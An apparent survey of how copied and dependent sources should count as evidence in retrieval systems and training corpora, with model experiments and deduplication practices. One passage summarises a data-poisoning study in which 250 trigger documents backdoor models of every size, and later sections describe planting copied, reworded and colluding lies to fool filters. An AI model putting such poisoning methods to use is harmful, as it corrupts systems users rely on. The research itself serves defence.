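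Removing identically worded reports was the worst rule at dependences of 0.3 and 0.6. In half of the problems, all six reports used the same sentence pattern, so the rule kept at most one report for each answer, even when the reports came from different sources. In the other half, every report was worded differently, so the rule removed nothing. Deduplication would be exact if it identified copies by their origins, removed them, and then applied the full calculation to the remaining reports.

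The overlap discount gives a report less weight the more it shares its source with others. With the settings Shao and colleagues used, each of the three agreeing reports counts as a fifth of a report, so together they count as 0.6 of one. This is too little even if two of them are pure copies of the third, because the three should then count as one report.

If a developer considered all four levels of dependence equally likely, the majority rule would have the lowest average mismatch, at 0.006, compared with 0.015 for counting everything and 0.020 for counting only the earliest reports.

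### Telling language models to count once

Shao and colleagues then gave 2,976 of these problems to two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5), two OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) and two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. Each model answered every problem with and without an instruction to use only the earliest original report from each source. The table shows how much the instruction reduced the mismatch. A negative number means the answers got worse.

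| Model | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | −0.007 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.078 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.026 | −0.001 | 0.013 | 0.043 |

Without the instruction, Opus and Sol gave answers within 0.001 of the exact probability on all but one or two of the 2,976 problems. With it, they followed the rule on every problem, so their answers had the rule's full error. At a dependence of 0, this raised their rate of wrong yes-or-no decisions by about 7 percentage points.

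Haiku overcounted, treating three fully dependent reports as 2.9 independent ones. The instruction therefore helped it when dependence was high and hurt it when dependence was low. Qwen and Gemma overcounted even more, treating the three reports as 3.4 and 5.5 independent ones, and gained the most at full dependence.

Luna erred in the opposite direction, giving the reports too little weight and often repeating the starting probability from the prompt. The instruction improved its answers at a dependence of 0, even though it almost never gave the answer the rule called for, except on problems where that answer was the starting probability. (Its gains at the other three levels were too small to distinguish from zero.) Checking whether a model follows a rule is therefore a poor way to find out whether the rule helps.

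A gentler note told the models that copies add nothing and that they should not overcount or undercount a source's other reports. This did almost no harm to the first four models, but it also helped less where they needed it. At full dependence it reduced Haiku's mismatch by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict rule. Listing the reports under source headings made little difference to those four models on average, but it nearly doubled Gemma's mismatch at full dependence, from 0.084 to 0.166.

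All these prompts gave the starting probability, the accuracy of the sources, the rate of misreading, the strength of the dependence and the origin of every report. A real system has to estimate most of this. In a smaller test, Shao and colleagues withheld the source accuracy and misreading rate and described the dependence only in words, such as "moderate", but still specified which reports shared a source. With the full figures, Opus and Sol had both come within 0.001 of the exact probability on all 998 problems. Without them, Opus did so on 319 and Sol on 435. Both still weighted the reports sensibly. At a dependence of 0.3, Opus counted three agreeing reports as 1.86 independent ones and Sol counted them as 1.71, compared with the exact 1.70.

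### Deciding whether to adopt a rule

A developer can test a rule on real questions without knowing the exact probabilities, as long as the right answers are known. The test uses the Brier score, which is the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A model that is always certain and right scores 0, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

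Suppose the evidence makes each of many claims 74% likely to be true, and a model answers 0.74 without a rule and 0.65 with it. The average Brier score is 0.74 × 0.26² + 0.26 × 0.74², or 0.1924, for the answer of 0.74 and 0.2005 for 0.65. The difference of 0.0081 is the square of 0.74 − 0.65, the mismatch the rule introduced. Comparing Brier scores on the same questions therefore measures the change in squared mismatch, although chance in the outcomes adds noise.

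The procedure that Shao and colleagues recommend goes roughly as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers, together with the documents the system would really use.
2. Run the same model on every question with and without the rule, in the answer format the finished product will use.
3. Subtract the Brier score with the rule from the score without it, and calculate a confidence interval for the average difference.
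4. Decide how large a gain would justify the rule's extra cost in computing, and adopt the rule only if the whole interval lies above that figure.
5. Repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes, and at regular intervals if the model's provider can update it without notice.

The answer format can greatly affect accuracy. When Shao and colleagues told Haiku to answer without showing any reasoning, the number of its answers within 0.001 of the exact probability fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

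If a rule typically moves the model's answers by 0.2 and the claims are about 70% likely to be true, the test needs around 1,300 questions to distinguish a gain of 0.01 from zero. Questions whose documents come from the same copy chain don't count as separate trials, so the developer should group them when calculating the confidence interval.

Results should also be reported separately for different kinds of dependence. Averaged over the four levels, the count-once instruction changed Haiku's mismatch by only 0.001, because a large loss at one end offset a large gain at the other. A developer might find that the instruction is worth applying to agency reprints but not to newspapers that do some of their own reporting.

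If a system already estimates the accuracy and dependence of its sources, its developer can generate artificial problems from those estimates and compare the model's answers with the exact answers. This method needs no labelled questions and has less noise, but its results are only as reliable as the estimates. Testing one model and one rule on the problems above took 5,952 requests.

### When nobody knows the dependence

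Engineers who combine readings from several sensors often don't know how far the errors are related. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends covariance intersection for this situation. For two estimates of one number, with error variances V₁ and V₂, the method gives the combined estimate a variance V, where

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses to make V small. If both variances are 1, V is 1 for every choice of w. Treating the estimates as independent would give 0.5, and the real variance of their average is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, depending on the correlation. Covariance intersection therefore never claims more certainty than the evidence supports, provided that the original variances were not too small.

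A drawback of the method is that it can waste good evidence. *State Estimation* (2026) criticizes it for treating all sources as totally correlated and ignoring any independent information they contain. When two estimates of a single number are combined, the variance of the result is never smaller than that of the better estimate. The method is more useful for estimating several quantities at once, for instance when one sensor locates a robot well from east to west and another from north to south.

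Denœux's cautious rule (2008) does a similar job for belief functions, which resemble probabilities but can leave some belief uncommitted. It combines bodies of evidence that may overlap, and combining a piece of evidence with itself leaves it unchanged. Roughly, the rule keeps only the strongest support for each conclusion.

The closest equivalent for a birthplace would be to count only the most reliable report on each side. If three reports that are 65% reliable and one that is 90% reliable all name Lyon, this method moves the probability of Lyon from 0.50 to 0.90, while treating the reports as independent moves it to 0.98. Shao and colleagues have not yet scored the cautious rule on their problems.

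Partial knowledge of the correlation should allow something better than either extreme, but the methods are less developed. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes fusion with no knowledge of the correlation as a mature field and fusion with partial knowledge as active research. A developer who is confident that the correlation lies between 0.3 and 0.6 can use 0.6 in Clemen and Winkler's formula. Three reports then count as 1.36, though they might be worth as much as 1.88, so this cautious choice undercounts them by at most about half a report. With ten reports, it could undercount by a little over one.

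## Weighting documents at retrieval

When a chatbot looks something up, a program can apply accuracy estimates and copying discounts before the chatbot answers. The program retrieves documents, extracts the answer each one supports, links the copies, looks up each source's estimated accuracy and adds up the discounted votes for each answer. It then passes the model either a filtered set of documents or a set with weights attached.

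### One question and eight documents

Suppose a user asks where the engineer was born. The developer first has to decide how many documents to fetch. Search software ranks documents by relevance to the question, and copies of a relevant page are about equally relevant, so a short list may contain only one story. Cho and Lee point out in *RARE* that the usual tests of retrieval assume documents overlap little, but real collections of financial reports, legal codes and patents are highly redundant. So it makes sense to fetch more documents than the model will read, perhaps 50, and to shorten the list only after grouping the copies. To keep the example small, the search here returns eight.

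The next step is to extract an answer from each document. A model could read all eight together, which takes less compute, but the majority might then influence how it reads an ambiguous passage. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes a system in which a separate copy of the model answers from each document alone. A small model can do this reading. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, use a model with 8 billion parameters to extract answers for a generator with 70 billion. Their program also merges different forms of one answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and keeps different dates separate. A document that doesn't answer the question should not be counted as a vote.

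Eight documents form only 28 pairs, so the program can check every pair for shared text, new names and figures, and agency credits. In this example, it finds that documents 2 to 5 are reprints of document 1. It then looks up each source's stored accuracy, preferably on the relevant subject, and uses the average for similar sites if a source has no record. A reprint should get the accuracy of the site the story came from, because that site did the research.

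| Document | Answer | Source accuracy | Full vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: biography site | Geneva | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 to 5: reprints of document 1 | Geneva | 0.6 | 2.7 each |
| 6: local history site | Geneva | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 7: trade magazine | Lyon | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 8: university archive | Lyon | 0.9 | 4.5 |

The votes follow the same formula as before, with ten possible wrong towns. The program still has to set how much of its vote each reprint keeps. A general copying rate such as 0.8 would be too low here, because the program has detected that this article is nearly identical to another. After Metales and colleagues removed boilerplate, 97% of such matches in their labelled sample were real, so each reprint might keep 3% of its vote. The chain then has 2.7 × 1.12, or 3.0 votes.

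| Rule | Geneva | Lyon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 6 | 2 | Geneva |
| One document per chain | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Accuracy-weighted, no discount | 16.2 | 7.2 | Geneva, probability above 0.999 |
| Accuracy-weighted, with discount | 5.7 | 7.2 | Lyon, probability 0.81 |

Removing the copies only produces a tie, and the archive's better record breaks it. The result is sensitive to both estimates. If the archive were right only 75% of the time, Lyon's probability would fall to 0.58. If each reprint kept a fifth of its vote, Geneva would become the more likely answer, with a probability of 0.59. The program should therefore use evidence about the particular document when it has any, and the site's general copying rate otherwise.

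### Systems that estimate reliability

Most existing systems estimate how reliable the evidence is without asking whether it is independent. An early example is the method of Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. It searches each source separately, and a language model answers from that source's documents or replies "I don't know". A program discards answers that don't fit the documents, groups those with the same meaning, and takes a weighted vote. The weights come from a set of test questions on which the program compares the sources with each other:

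reliability = share of a source's answers that match the weighted vote

weight = N × reliability − 1

The program starts by giving all N sources equal weight, then repeats the two steps, as in data fusion. A source that is right one time in N gets a weight of zero.

In one example, six simulated sources are queried about when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* returns. Three give no answer, two give November 2018, and one gives November 2017, which is correct. The two sources with the wrong date have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and the source with the right date has 0.89. Weighting by reliability therefore selects November 2017, by 4.3 to 1.5, whereas plain voting selects November 2018.

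Querying every source requires too many model calls when there are many sources. Hwang and colleagues reduced the number by starting with the most reliable source and working down until four had given a relevant answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Choosing the four most reliable sources without checking whether they had anything relevant gave 68.9% accuracy.

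They also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a social media account by checking each claim against the top 20 results from Google News. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, against measured values of 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. These results are encouraging, but the method does not detect copying, and the top 20 results may well include several reprints of one agency story.

In MultiRAG, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MultiRAG*, describe, copies can actively raise the score. The system turns documents into linked facts and gives more confidence to those that resemble other facts about the same attribute. It measures the resemblance as

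S = I / (H₁ + H₂)

where I is the mutual information, meaning how much one set of values reveals about the other, and the H's measure how varied each set is. For an exact copy, I equals H₁ and H₂, so S is one half, the highest value the formula can reach. Wu and colleagues report gains of more than 10% over other methods on multi-source retrieval, but they treat redundancy mainly as a computing cost.

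*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed for questions that take several steps of reasoning. A language model splits each document into short claims and scores the credibility of each claim in advance. For each question, the program combines that score with relevance and keeps only the best claims that don't repeat each other. It outperformed earlier methods on three sets of questions with planted misinformation. Dropping repeated claims stops copies from filling the prompt, but it also reduces five independent investigations that reach the same result to one claim. The scoring model would also have little basis for judging a claim about an obscure engineer's birthplace.

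Hossain and colleagues focus on disagreement between passages. Their program divides each passage's support between the possible answers and an uncommitted remainder. Suppose one passage gives 0.8 to Lyon, another gives 0.8 to Geneva, and each leaves 0.2 uncommitted. The usual rule for combining such evidence discards the conflict and gives each city 0.44, with only 0.11 uncommitted. At its most cautious setting, their rule gives each city 0.16 and leaves 0.68 uncommitted. The model then answers, explains the conflict or declines to answer, depending on the size of the remainder. On a set of ambiguous questions, the hallucination rate was 34.8%, compared with 45.3% for an earlier method. But the cautious setting would not help with copies, because five passages that each give Geneva 0.8 leave only 0.2⁵, or 0.0003, uncommitted, whether or not they are reprints.

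### Spreading trust between documents

Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, link documents that share a source, support each other or contradict each other. Each document i gets a trust score tᵢ between 0 and 1, and the program chooses the scores that minimise the sum of three terms:

w × (tᵢ − tⱼ)² for each pair that shares a source or agrees

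w × (tᵢ + tⱼ − 1)² for each pair that disagrees

λ × (tᵢ − yᵢ)² for each document with user feedback

Here w is the program's confidence in the link, y is high for a document that users found reliable and low for one they didn't, and λ sets the importance of feedback.

In the eight-document example, the first two terms are zero whenever all the Geneva documents have one score and the Lyon documents have 1 minus that score, so agreement alone isn't enough to determine which town is right. But if one user reports that document 2 is wrong, and y is 0.1, the best solution gives all six Geneva documents 0.1 and both Lyon documents 0.9. Copy links are useful here because one correction changes the score of every reprint.

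Before any feedback arrives, the copies have an advantage because the program sets each document's starting score by adding up its supporting links and subtracting its contradictions. If every link has a weight of 1, each Geneva document gets 5 − 2 = 3 and each Lyon document gets 1 − 6 = −5. Same-source links make the documents' scores similar but don't reduce how much each document counts.

Li and Chen found better retrieval and more correct answers on three question sets, even with sparse or noisy feedback. For two of the sets, they had to invent the source groups, and they put true and contradictory documents in separate groups. Same-source links in those two sets therefore never joined a true document to a false one, which makes the task easier than on the web.

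### Systems that group dependent documents

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, address the step after copy detection. Their program takes the groups as input, removes exact copies within each group, keeps passages that add information, and gives the model one record per group.

One experiment measured the effect of grouping passages incorrectly. The prompt presented four 40-word passages supporting one side of a question as either one record or four, with the same words in the same order. When the passages came from one source, splitting them into four records raised the probability of that side by 10 to 33 percentage points across four small models. When they came from four sources, merging them into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

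Some of this effect came from the extra headers and record numbers. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same six slots and the same length, the difference ranged from 0.6 to 13.3 points and was clearly above zero in 12 of 16 comparisons. In another test, four texts of different kinds restated one product brief. Splitting them into separate records raised the brief's influence by 27 points in Phi-4-mini but lowered it by 4 in Mistral-7B. MinHash found none of the links between these texts. Sentence embeddings separated the groups correctly, although the researchers had written the texts from fixed templates.

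A record with all four passages from one source moved the models 3 to 30 points further than a record with only one passage, so a developer should keep more than the earliest document in each chain. If one newspaper added an interview to the agency's story, the chain's record should include the interview. If the interview supplies separate evidence for the answer, it should also get its own vote.

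Two further proposals apply a discount outside the model. Liu and colleagues describe a position paper by Irwan Rahadi, *Counting copies as evidence* (2026), which proposes estimating a graph of the documents' origins, calculating the effective number of independent reports and discounting clusters of copies in the vote. *Consensus Is Not Evidence*, which Shao and colleagues summarise, deals with several retrieval runs that return some of the same documents. The overlap discount that Shao and colleagues scored on their test problems adapts its rule.

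| System | Estimates the reliability of | Treatment of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Sources | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Facts | None, and similarity raises confidence |
| Jiang and colleagues | Single claims | Drops repeated claims |
| Hossain and colleagues | Each passage's support for an answer | None |
| Li and Chen | Documents | Links them but doesn't discount them |
| Liu and colleagues | Nothing | One record per group, with the groups supplied |
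| Metales and colleagues | Nothing | Detects chains and keeps one report from each |

No system in the table both estimates source accuracy and detects dependence between sources, as Dong and colleagues' 2009 program did for tabular data. A developer could combine Hwang and colleagues' weights with a chain detector, but would have to link the copies before estimating accuracy so that copiers don't appear reliable.

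### Enforcing the weight or describing it

The program can apply the discount itself, by removing copies or counting the votes, or it can describe the documents' origins in the prompt and let the model decide. Models' responses to these descriptions range from ignoring them to rejecting everything with a shared origin.

Metales and colleagues also tested removing copied reports. They simulated a stream of reports in which each false claim had one original and ten exact copies, and the detector linked 92% of the copies. The same four models judged each claim from up to ten reports, with the linked copies either included or removed.

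| Model | False claims accepted, all reports | One report per chain | True claims accepted, all reports | One report per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Removing copies helped all four models, including phi4, which the notes had not affected, and it lost few true claims. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least because that model accepts a claim from a single report. It made no difference when the copies were reworded, because the text detector linked none of them.

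Removal therefore seems the better default, because it doesn't depend on how a model interprets a note and it shortens the prompt. But the model can't correct a wrong merge, because it never sees the removed document. The program should keep the full list of documents for users who want to check the sources.

Passing weights to the model makes more sense with models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which combined dependent reports almost exactly when the prompt gave them all the figures. But a model that receives both the documents and the program's probability may count the same evidence twice. For short factual questions, it is safer to let the program choose the answer and the model write the sentence. For longer answers, the model needs the documents, and a developer should compare the model's accuracy with and without the weights before adopting them.

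### Failures and how to notice them

On a scarce topic, all eight documents may belong to one chain. If the original source has an accuracy of 0.6, its answer has a 0.6 probability of being correct, and the system should report that it found only one source. Requiring two chains would be too strict. In the simulation by Metales and colleagues, such a rule without a judge accepted 80% of true claims when a fifth of them had a single source, but only 22% when four fifths did. Accuracy estimates are also weakest on these topics, because there is little to check a source against. A developer can spot the problem by recording, for each subject, the number of chains behind each answer and the share of questions the system declines.

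The discount can also cause a true answer to lose if it appears only in a chain. Suppose an agency with an accuracy of 0.9 correctly reports Lyon and four papers reprint it, while two independent sites with accuracies of 0.6 say Geneva. If the reprints' votes count for nothing, Lyon has 4.5 votes and Geneva 5.4, so Lyon's probability is only 0.28. Plain voting would have correctly chosen Lyon, five to two. If the search found only the reprints and the program used a reprinting paper's accuracy of 0.6, Lyon's probability would be 0.06.

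To catch this, the program should log every question on which the discount changes the winner, and someone should check a sample. It also helps to compute the score from *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), which is the number of documents that contradict a claim divided by the number that either support or contradict it. In the eight-document example, the score for Lyon is 6/8, or 0.75, if the program counts documents, and 2/4, or 0.5, if it counts chains. A large gap between the two scores shows that a chain accounts for much of the disagreement.

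Outdated majorities are harder to fix because nobody has copied anything. If a company moves from Lyon to Geneva, six accurate sites may still have old pages that name Lyon, while only two have newer ones. Since the six didn't copy each other, the discount still counts all six at full weight. Giving recent pages more weight would help with headquarters but not with birthplaces, so the program needs a separate rule for facts that can change. A large difference in age between the documents that support an answer and those that contradict it is a sign of this problem. Stored accuracies also go out of date. Hwang and colleagues mention the risk that a reliable account is hacked and suddenly publishes many false claims.

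Logs can help a developer decide where to look, but they can't establish which answer is right. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) similarly proves that when agents share a representation of the evidence, no statistic of their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. A developer therefore needs a regular supply of questions with dated answers that have been checked independently. *ConflictScore* reports a review of 50 of its apparent errors, in which 28 were faulty labels, some of them outdated.

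The same questions can be used to test the pipeline with planted copies. *GraphEcho* (2026), which tests agents that read graphs, has a suitable design. It starts with two opposing pieces of evidence, adds four more representations of one of them, and compares the result with the result when the evidence comes from five distinct origins. If the pipeline works, the extra copies should barely change the answer, while the distinct origins should change it clearly.

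Finally, weighting documents takes time. Reading eight documents separately requires eight extra model calls, although they can run in parallel. Fetching 50 documents instead of eight raises the number of pairs to compare from 28 to 1,225, so the program should save the slower checks for doubtful pairs. Average delay is a poor measure to monitor because the questions with the most copies are likely to take longest. If the system falls back on unweighted documents whenever linking takes too long, it will drop the discount on those questions. The developer should record how often this happens and how many documents were involved.

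## Curating pretraining and continual-training data

A retrieval system can add up the discounted votes before the model answers. Pretraining has no such step, so a developer who wants copies to count for less has to change the training data, though this doesn't work quite like a vote. The developer can keep only one document from each copy chain, or keep them all but sample the chain less often. The developer can also estimate which claims are true and remove text that makes false ones, or label each document with its source so that the model might learn which sources to trust.

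### Why a training weight differs from a vote

Agreement between independent sources multiplies the odds of a claim, but in training each document only adds to a count. Suppose k pages name Lyon and m pages name Geneva, all independent and each with accuracy A in a choice between the two. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give Lyon a probability of

k / (k + m)

while a vote would give Lyon odds of

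(A / (1 − A))^(k − m)

In the earlier example, ten independent pages name Lyon, and thirty copies of one page name Geneva. Removing the duplicates leaves ten pages against one, so the model would answer Lyon 91% of the time. The vote gives Lyon 99.6% if each site has an accuracy of 0.65. The gap is larger when there are few pages and they come from accurate sites. With three pages against one, all from sites that are right 90% of the time, the majority answer gets 75% in the text and 99% in the vote.

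Weighting documents by accuracy doesn't make an answer's share of mentions match its probability. In the eight-document example, Lyon had 7.2 discounted votes and Geneva 5.7, which made Lyon 81% probable. If a developer sampled documents in proportion to those votes, only 56% of the mentions would name Lyon. To reach 81%, the developer would have to calculate the probability first and then choose documents to match it.

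A sampling weight also applies to a whole document, which may make dozens of claims. If an agency story gets the engineer's birthplace wrong and everything else right, sampling it less often weakens the correct claims too. Some deduplication programs work on passages instead. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes one that thins out repeated passages in a corpus of 6.28 trillion tokens (word fragments). Sampling only the copied passages less often would leave a newspaper's own interview at full weight.

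How well a model learns a fact depends on how the fact is worded as well as how often it appears. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a small model twenty invented facts one after another, then asked it about the first nineteen. It answered 2.9% of the questions correctly when it had learned each fact from a repeated statement, and 36.8% when it had learned from varied examples. Identical copies of a statement may therefore teach a model less than the same number of rewordings.

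When a document appears in training also affects whether the model memorises it. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted texts such as book passages and invented biographies into pretraining data up to 256 times each. The finished model had not memorised the texts if they appeared only in the first quarter of training, and it memorised more if they appeared only in the last quarter than if they were spread throughout. The models also sometimes learned one fact from a biography and missed another. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models forgot some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times within 20,000 training steps, while learning some that had appeared ten times or fewer.

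### Ordinary deduplication

Developers already remove duplicates from training text, for reasons that have little to do with weighing evidence. Repetition makes models memorise text, and careful deduplication reduces this and often improves general performance. *FictionalQA* (2025) summarises the early research, including an influential 2022 paper by Lee and colleagues.

Deduplication already removes many copied news stories. *Dolma* (2024), which describes a corpus of three trillion tokens, gives the same article appearing in several online newspapers as an example of what its developers wanted to remove. They dropped 53.2% of documents for having a repeated web address, then 14.9% of the rest, mostly for having identical text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer procedure that removes identical documents, then near-duplicates, and finally passages that recur across documents. The *Beam Model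 Technical Report* describes keeping the document from the higher-ranked source when two match, while also considering quality. This is the closest of the three to a source-level policy, although the ranking concerns where the text came from, not who did the research.

Deduplication only partly corrects for copying. Reworded copies survive because the detectors compare wording. Some near-identical copies can also survive because developers divide very large corpora into parts and deduplicate each part separately. For Olmo 3, they split 12.7 billion documents into 32 parts. If they assigned documents at random, about twenty copies from a chain of thirty near-copies would remain in the corpus.

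### Corpora that repeat copied text on purpose

Some developers remove duplicates and then add repetition back, giving more weight to text that had many copies because they treat duplication as a sign of quality. *LLM360 K2* (2025) argues that some duplicates may indirectly indicate good content and recommends recording how many each document had. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes a model trained on about 12 trillion tokens, calls the number of years a document stays online "a simple but effective quality signal".

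According to *FineWeb2* (2025), the developers of the TxT360 corpus repeated a document three times if it had 2 to 5 copies, five times if it had up to 100, eight times if it had up to 1,000, and ten times if it had more. *FineWeb2* criticises these weights because the most heavily duplicated documents are generally of lower quality. The FineWeb2 developers instead based their weights on how often their quality filters rejected documents from clusters of each size. In most languages, the rejection rate was highest for documents with no copies and for those with very many. They repeated documents ten times at the cluster size with the lowest rejection rate, once where the rate was above average, and an intermediate number of times otherwise. Models trained on the result did better on benchmarks.

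The table applies these weights to the ten Lyon pages and thirty Geneva copies. The last column assumes that the model reproduces the frequencies.

| Treatment of the Geneva copies | Times the Geneva page appears | Probability of Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every copy | 30 | 75% |
| Highest weight in *FineWeb2* | 10 | 50% |
| TxT360 weight | 5 | 33% |
| Keep one copy | 1 | 9% |
| Vote, for comparison | | 0.4% |

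So these schemes give copied stories more weight than a deduplicated corpus does, but for large chains they still give copies less weight than the raw web does. Under the TxT360 weights, however, a story with two copies appears three times, which is more often than on the web. Most of the news chains that Metales and colleagues found involved only two outlets.

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus that also gives more weight to larger clusters, but caps the weight of very large ones because they tend to be spam or boilerplate. Duplicates can also stay in a corpus by default. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes removing near-duplicates within each of 96 web crawls but not across them, so a page that stayed online could appear many times.

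Cluster size counts both repeated captures of a page that one site keeps online for years and copies of the same text on many sites. Neither is corroboration, but a developer could count them separately and reward only pages that stay online. The developer could also stop using duplicate counts to measure quality. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports better results from using a quality classifier to set the number of repetitions than from using duplicate counts alone.

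The benchmarks used to make these choices measure general ability. A weight that raises benchmark scores may still make a model less accurate on the few claims for which the data contains both a copied error and the correct version.

### What repetition does to a model's answers

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested the effect of repeated false claims. They continued training four Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known subjects. Each statement gave either the right answer or a plausible wrong one, such as "ball" for the object that hockey players hit. The researchers wrote the statements in several styles, including news reports and forum posts, and varied the share that was false.

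| Share of statements that were false | Answers that gave the false value |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

Between a quarter and a third of the answers typically matched neither value. At 50%, the models still gave the false value less often than the statements did, probably because they had already learned the right answers. The changes tended to come suddenly after long stable periods.

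The experiment shows that repeated text can overwrite a known fact. It doesn't show how many false documents this would take in an ordinary corpus, because the models were trained only on statements about the tested facts. A 10% share here means 10% of all the training text about those facts.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text, to which they added 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents. Each malicious document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter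 model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

That result is about hidden triggers and does not show that 250 pages are enough to change every fact. Presumably nothing in the clean text taught the models a different response to the trigger, whereas a false birthplace for a famous person competes with thousands of pages that give the right one. An obscure engineer may have only a handful of such pages, so the finding is probably most relevant to obscure subjects. Wei and colleagues also found that, for ordinary text, the same number of copies left a weaker trace when diluted in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion.

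In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours the truth when correct and incorrect answers are equally common, using small models trained on 5,000 mathematics problems with one solution of each kind. When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models (86 million parameters) assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution. When one false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, the correct solution got no more than 49% at any model size. Mathematics problems differ from facts such as birthplaces, but the result gives little reason to expect training alone to filter out consistent errors.

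### A model that learns from the news

Metales and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student model on the claims that passed a filter in the simulated stream of reports described earlier. The reports arrived over 30 simulated days. Each simulation contained 400 true facts about invented people, 100 genuine changes to facts the student already knew, and 171 lies. Half of the lies concerned invented people and half contradicted known facts. Half of the true claims came from a single chain of reports, and the rest from two or three independent chains.

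The researchers spread the lies in three ways: as one report with ten exact copies, as one report with ten rewordings, or through two sources that coordinated without copying each other (collusion). The simulated detector linked most of the exact copies but none of the rewordings. The researchers then used an acceptance rule to choose which claims the student would train on. The table shows the percentage accepted under each rule.

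| Rule for accepting a claim | True claims | Lies: exact copies | Lies: rewordings | Lies: collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first report | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After three reports | 25 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| After two chains | 50 | 57 | 100 | 100 |
| Simulated judge with 90% accuracy | 90 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Two chains and the simulated judge | 44 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| phi4 judges all reports | 51 | 57 | 67 | 60 |
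| phi4 judges one report per chain | 50 | 33 | 67 | 60 |

Counting reports was the worst rule, because it accepted every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims. It stopped the colluding sources only because there were just two. Counting chains without a judge also failed, because a single undetected copy counted as a second source, and the rule rejected every true claim that had only one source.

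When phi4 was the judge, showing it only one report per chain reduced the share of copied lies about invented people that the student absorbed from 83% to 51%. The share of new facts the student learned fell only from 59% to 56%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts claims more readily, the share of these lies absorbed barely changed (88% to 87%). When Llama 3.2 saw all the reports, using it as a filter was worse than not filtering, because 41% of the claims it accepted were false, compared with 25% if the student had learned every claim. All four judges also rejected many genuine updates, and the student learned only 15% to 38% of them.

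Once a lie was accepted, repetition made almost no difference. The student absorbed 86% of the copied lies about invented people when it trained on every report and 83% when it trained on each claim once, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the student also kept rehearsing claims it had already accepted, 32 at a time, so even a claim it accepted once could reappear many times. The result suggests that, for a learner of this kind, the decision to accept a claim matters more than how often the claim then appears. It doesn't show that copies are harmless in pretraining, which normally has no such rehearsal.

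### The same test on real articles

Metales and colleagues then ran real copy detectors on 15,084 news articles. They inserted each claim after the first line of the articles chosen to carry it. They put copied lies into real chains of reprints from at least 11 outlets, and reworded lies into sets of ten articles that phi4 had rewritten from one original. In some of these sets, phi4 also invented details to make the copies look like separate reporting. They put colluding lies into pairs of independent reports of one event. The detectors compared text and named entities, and the judge read only the outlet's name and the claim.

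| Rule for accepting a claim | True claims | Lies: exact copies | Lies: rewrites | Lies: rewrites with invented details | Lies: collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, all reports | 51 | 57 | 67 | 67 | 62 |
| phi4, one report per chain | 49 | 9 | 14 | 34 | 61 |
| Llama 3.2, all reports | 34 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2, one report per chain | 24 | 7 | 9 | 25 | 30 |
| Two chains, no judge | 50 | 1 | 10 | 45 | 99 |

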